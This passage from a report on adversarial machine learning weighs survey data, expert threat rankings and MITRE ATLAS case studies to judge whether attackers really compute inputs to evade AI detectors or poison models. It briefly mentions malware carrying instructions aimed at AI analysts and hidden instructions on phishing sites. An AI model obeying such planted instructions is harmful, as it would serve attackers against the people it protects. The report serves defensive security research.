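Whether an attack is possible depends on what outsiders can access. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). The table shows the percentage who gave outsiders each kind of access. The rest gave neither answer.

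| Can outsiders do this? | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| See the training data | 6.6 | 71.6 |
| See the model itself | 7.7 | 75.5 |
| Submit inputs | 39.5 | 48.1 |
| See the outputs | 49.1 | 37.0 |

Only 4.1% of respondents described a system open to white-box evasion, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries and another 16% set no limit, while only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000. Yet eight of the 11 black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible against about 24% of the systems.

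Research on poisoning was further from practice. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier survey, 13 assumed that the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Grosse and colleagues estimate that fewer than 11% of their participants took between 10% and 30% of their training data from public sources. But 48% adapted models that someone else had trained, which gives an attacker another way to attack.

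These figures describe AI systems in general, since only 13.7% of the participants worked at cybersecurity companies. A mail provider cannot stop strangers from sending email, so its filter is more exposed than the average system. The survey also left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. A company that screens content with a commercial language model in 2026 may be using one that attackers can practise on in private.

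Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues (2023), in *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations*, asked 22 experts to rate 33 ways in which attackers could use AI. Half of the experts were academics and half worked in industry or government, and they answered in 2022 or earlier. Each threat's score was

*H* · ((*P* + *A*)/2) / *D*

where *H* is the harm, *P* the attacker's profit, *A* how easy the attack is to carry out, and *D* how easy it is to defeat, all on a scale from 0 to 1. A score above 1 counted as a significant threat. Impersonation, for instance by faked voice calls, came first. Evading intrusion detection came last of the 24 significant threats (the results section counts 23). That category included malware detectors on individual computers, while evading email filters ranked higher.

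The experts thought intrusion evasion was easy to defeat, perhaps because attackers cannot test their methods inside the target's network. The dispute described earlier shows that this does not hold for every detector. The scores are also sensitive to small differences of opinion. If *H* and *P* are 0.8, *A* is 0.6 and *D* is 0.5, the score is 1.12. Raising *D* to 0.6, little more than half a point on the experts' seven-point scale, lowers the score to 0.93, and the threat no longer counts as significant. The ranking records the informed opinion of only 22 people and is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen.

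A newer comparison adds little on that question. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni network. The academic side consisted of students who tried to poison a chatbot's training data as an exercise, which held their interest. Among the professionals, a background in security was associated with more concern about attacks on models, but a background in machine learning was not. Only one of the six correlations tested, the one for privacy, would survive a standard correction for multiple tests.

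### What MITRE ATLAS collects

MITRE ATLAS is the most widely used collection of attacks on AI systems. It lists an attacker's aims at each stage (called tactics), techniques for achieving them, countermeasures and case studies. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks.

The number of case studies in ATLAS has grown quickly. MITRE (2021) counted 15 in October 2021, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives 33 for September 2025. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives 57 case studies and 170 techniques. The figure of 57 probably dates from around May 2026, because CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* gives about the same number of techniques for that month's release. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so the total may have risen since.

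ATLAS has grown partly because companies contribute to it, so its growth does not measure the growth of attacks. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase that added more than 20 case studies and much new material on language models and agents. Security companies also submit their own discoveries, such as Trend Micro's case about data poisoning against a model hosted in the cloud.

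ATLAS includes both crimes and demonstrations because it is meant to help defenders prepare, and a defender planning an exercise can learn as much from a successful test as from a theft. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), its content comes from real cases and from demonstrations by red teams, which are testers who play the attacker. ATLAS includes MITRE's own demonstration of a printed patch against a face identification service, as well as the ID.me and Shanghai frauds, in which the criminals used wigs and animated photographs without computing any adversarial inputs.

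In September 2025 MITRE began to label each technique by the strength of the evidence for it. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it. The labels make it easier to set aside purely academic attacks. But one incident is enough to make a technique "realized", so the label does not show whether the technique is common.

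ATLAS is also missing some known incidents. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists eight cases from the AI Incident Database that ATLAS lacked, and classes six as traditional attacks and two as adversarial.

### Rare, or rarely seen?

This evidence may mean that computed attacks are rare because attackers do not need them. In May 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy repeated that there was no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade an intrusion detector in the real world.

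Simple tricks also take fewer resources. Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a 2022 Twitter discussion in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common takes more resources than finding an evasive input. Berlin bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale.

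The other reading is that successful evasion is common but goes unnoticed, and that capable AI systems are making computed attacks practical. The first claim is plausible. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), the AI Incident Database relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers. Few of them can see which messages a mail filter wrongly delivered, let alone why. Two search results for "evasion" would be expected whether evasion is rare or frequent but unrecognised, so they are weak evidence for either reading.

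The definition of a computed attack also matters, because real attackers may use software to search for evasive inputs without computing gradients. Nasr and colleagues, who fooled Gmail's file-type model, point out that an attacker without gradients could use random search instead.

Cheaper AI makes evasion easier with both simple tricks and computed attacks, so it does not necessarily make attackers switch methods. Suppose that criminals send 100,000 phishing emails and earn an average of 5 cents from each one delivered. Simple tricks get 30% delivered, for $1,500, and a computed attack would get 60% delivered, for $3,000. The extra $1,500 from one campaign would not cover a tool that costs $10,000 to build, but it would cover one that an AI system can build for $500. If the criminals also use AI to vary their simple tricks, and that gets 55% delivered at almost no cost, the computed attack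 adds only $250 and is no longer worth $500.

### Criminals' use of AI in 2025 and 2026

Recent reports show that criminals use AI to produce more material, but not that they use it to compute evasive inputs. *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026) is a November interview with Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat research at HUMAN Security. Kaye said that, as far as she knew, she had not analysed any malware written entirely by AI in that job, though she named VoidLink, which Check Point had disclosed, as an example of such malware. She does see scripts that look AI-written, with a tidy comment for every function and sometimes emojis.

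Compiling the code removes such comments, and Kaye finds it hard to tell whether AI helped create a custom method of disguising the code. Her experience therefore cannot show how much malware criminals have altered with AI.

The clearest change she describes is in advertising fraud, where campaigns that once used tens of mobile apps now use hundreds because AI makes the content so easy to produce. The apps look mass-produced and share technical features, so they are too similar to hide their common origin, a weakness Berlin described in 2022. This may change as AI systems improve, since the rewriting experiments on malware and social media posts show that AI can produce real variety.

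Evidence from AI companies and MITRE is more about break-ins than about evading classifiers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) present a year of Anthropic's investigations into attackers who use AI. They question the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication, or range of techniques, shows how dangerous that attacker is. One would expect that assumption to be less reliable if AI supplies skills that attackers lack. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October release of ATT&CK added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure and techniques that rely on AI. Neither source describes an attacker searching for inputs that a particular detector would misclassify.

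The malware Talos collected, which contains instructions addressed to AI analysts, is better evidence that criminals now target models directly. But copying these instructions as a comment from one script to another is as simple as blurring a logo.

For phishing and social media, the more elaborate attacks still come from laboratories. Koide and colleagues found no clear examples of hidden instructions on real phishing sites. The automatically rewritten bot posts and harmful Chinese texts described earlier also came from researchers, and nobody knows how many spammers use the same methods.

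The evidence so far supports the first reading about methods, because most documented attacks are simple. It only partly supports the second reading. AI has made variants easier to produce, and an attacker can now search systematically without understanding gradients, but it is unknown whether many attackers do so.

### Data that would settle it

The most useful data would be a sample of the attacks that detectors miss. Random checks seldom find rare attacks, so a mail provider would do better to review delivered messages that users or other security products later identified as malicious. It would still need some random checks, because users and other products may also miss the best-disguised messages.

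Investigators could then undo each apparent trick and see whether the score changes. They could also run the message through a second detector with a different architecture. A blurred logo should make detection harder for both, whereas many inputs computed to evade the deployed detector would not fool the second one. Some would, so the test is imperfect. Still, if nearly all of several thousand misses contained familiar tricks, it would be hard to dispute that attackers were relying on those tricks. A large group of misses that fooled only the deployed model would be strong evidence that attackers were computing inputs to evade it.

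Incident reports would help more if they recorded how the attacker altered the object, how many attempts this took, what the attacker gained and how somebody noticed the attack. They should also distinguish using AI to write a message from using it to find a version that evades detection. At present, both may appear as "AI-enabled" attacks.

Investigators could see an attacker's search in a detector's logs, for example as hundreds of similar files whose scores gradually fall. Even the organisers of the 2021 phishing contest recorded only the contestants' submissions, not each query, so nobody can reconstruct exactly how the winners found their pages. Apruzzese and colleagues have published the contest data and screenshots of their 100 phishing pages, but few companies share anything similar, partly because logs contain customers' private messages. Companies could instead share scores, times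 and fingerprints of the objects. Logs would not reveal an attacker who practised on a substitute model or on a product installed at home. Investigators would probably need the attacker's own tools to identify those attacks, for instance from a seized computer.
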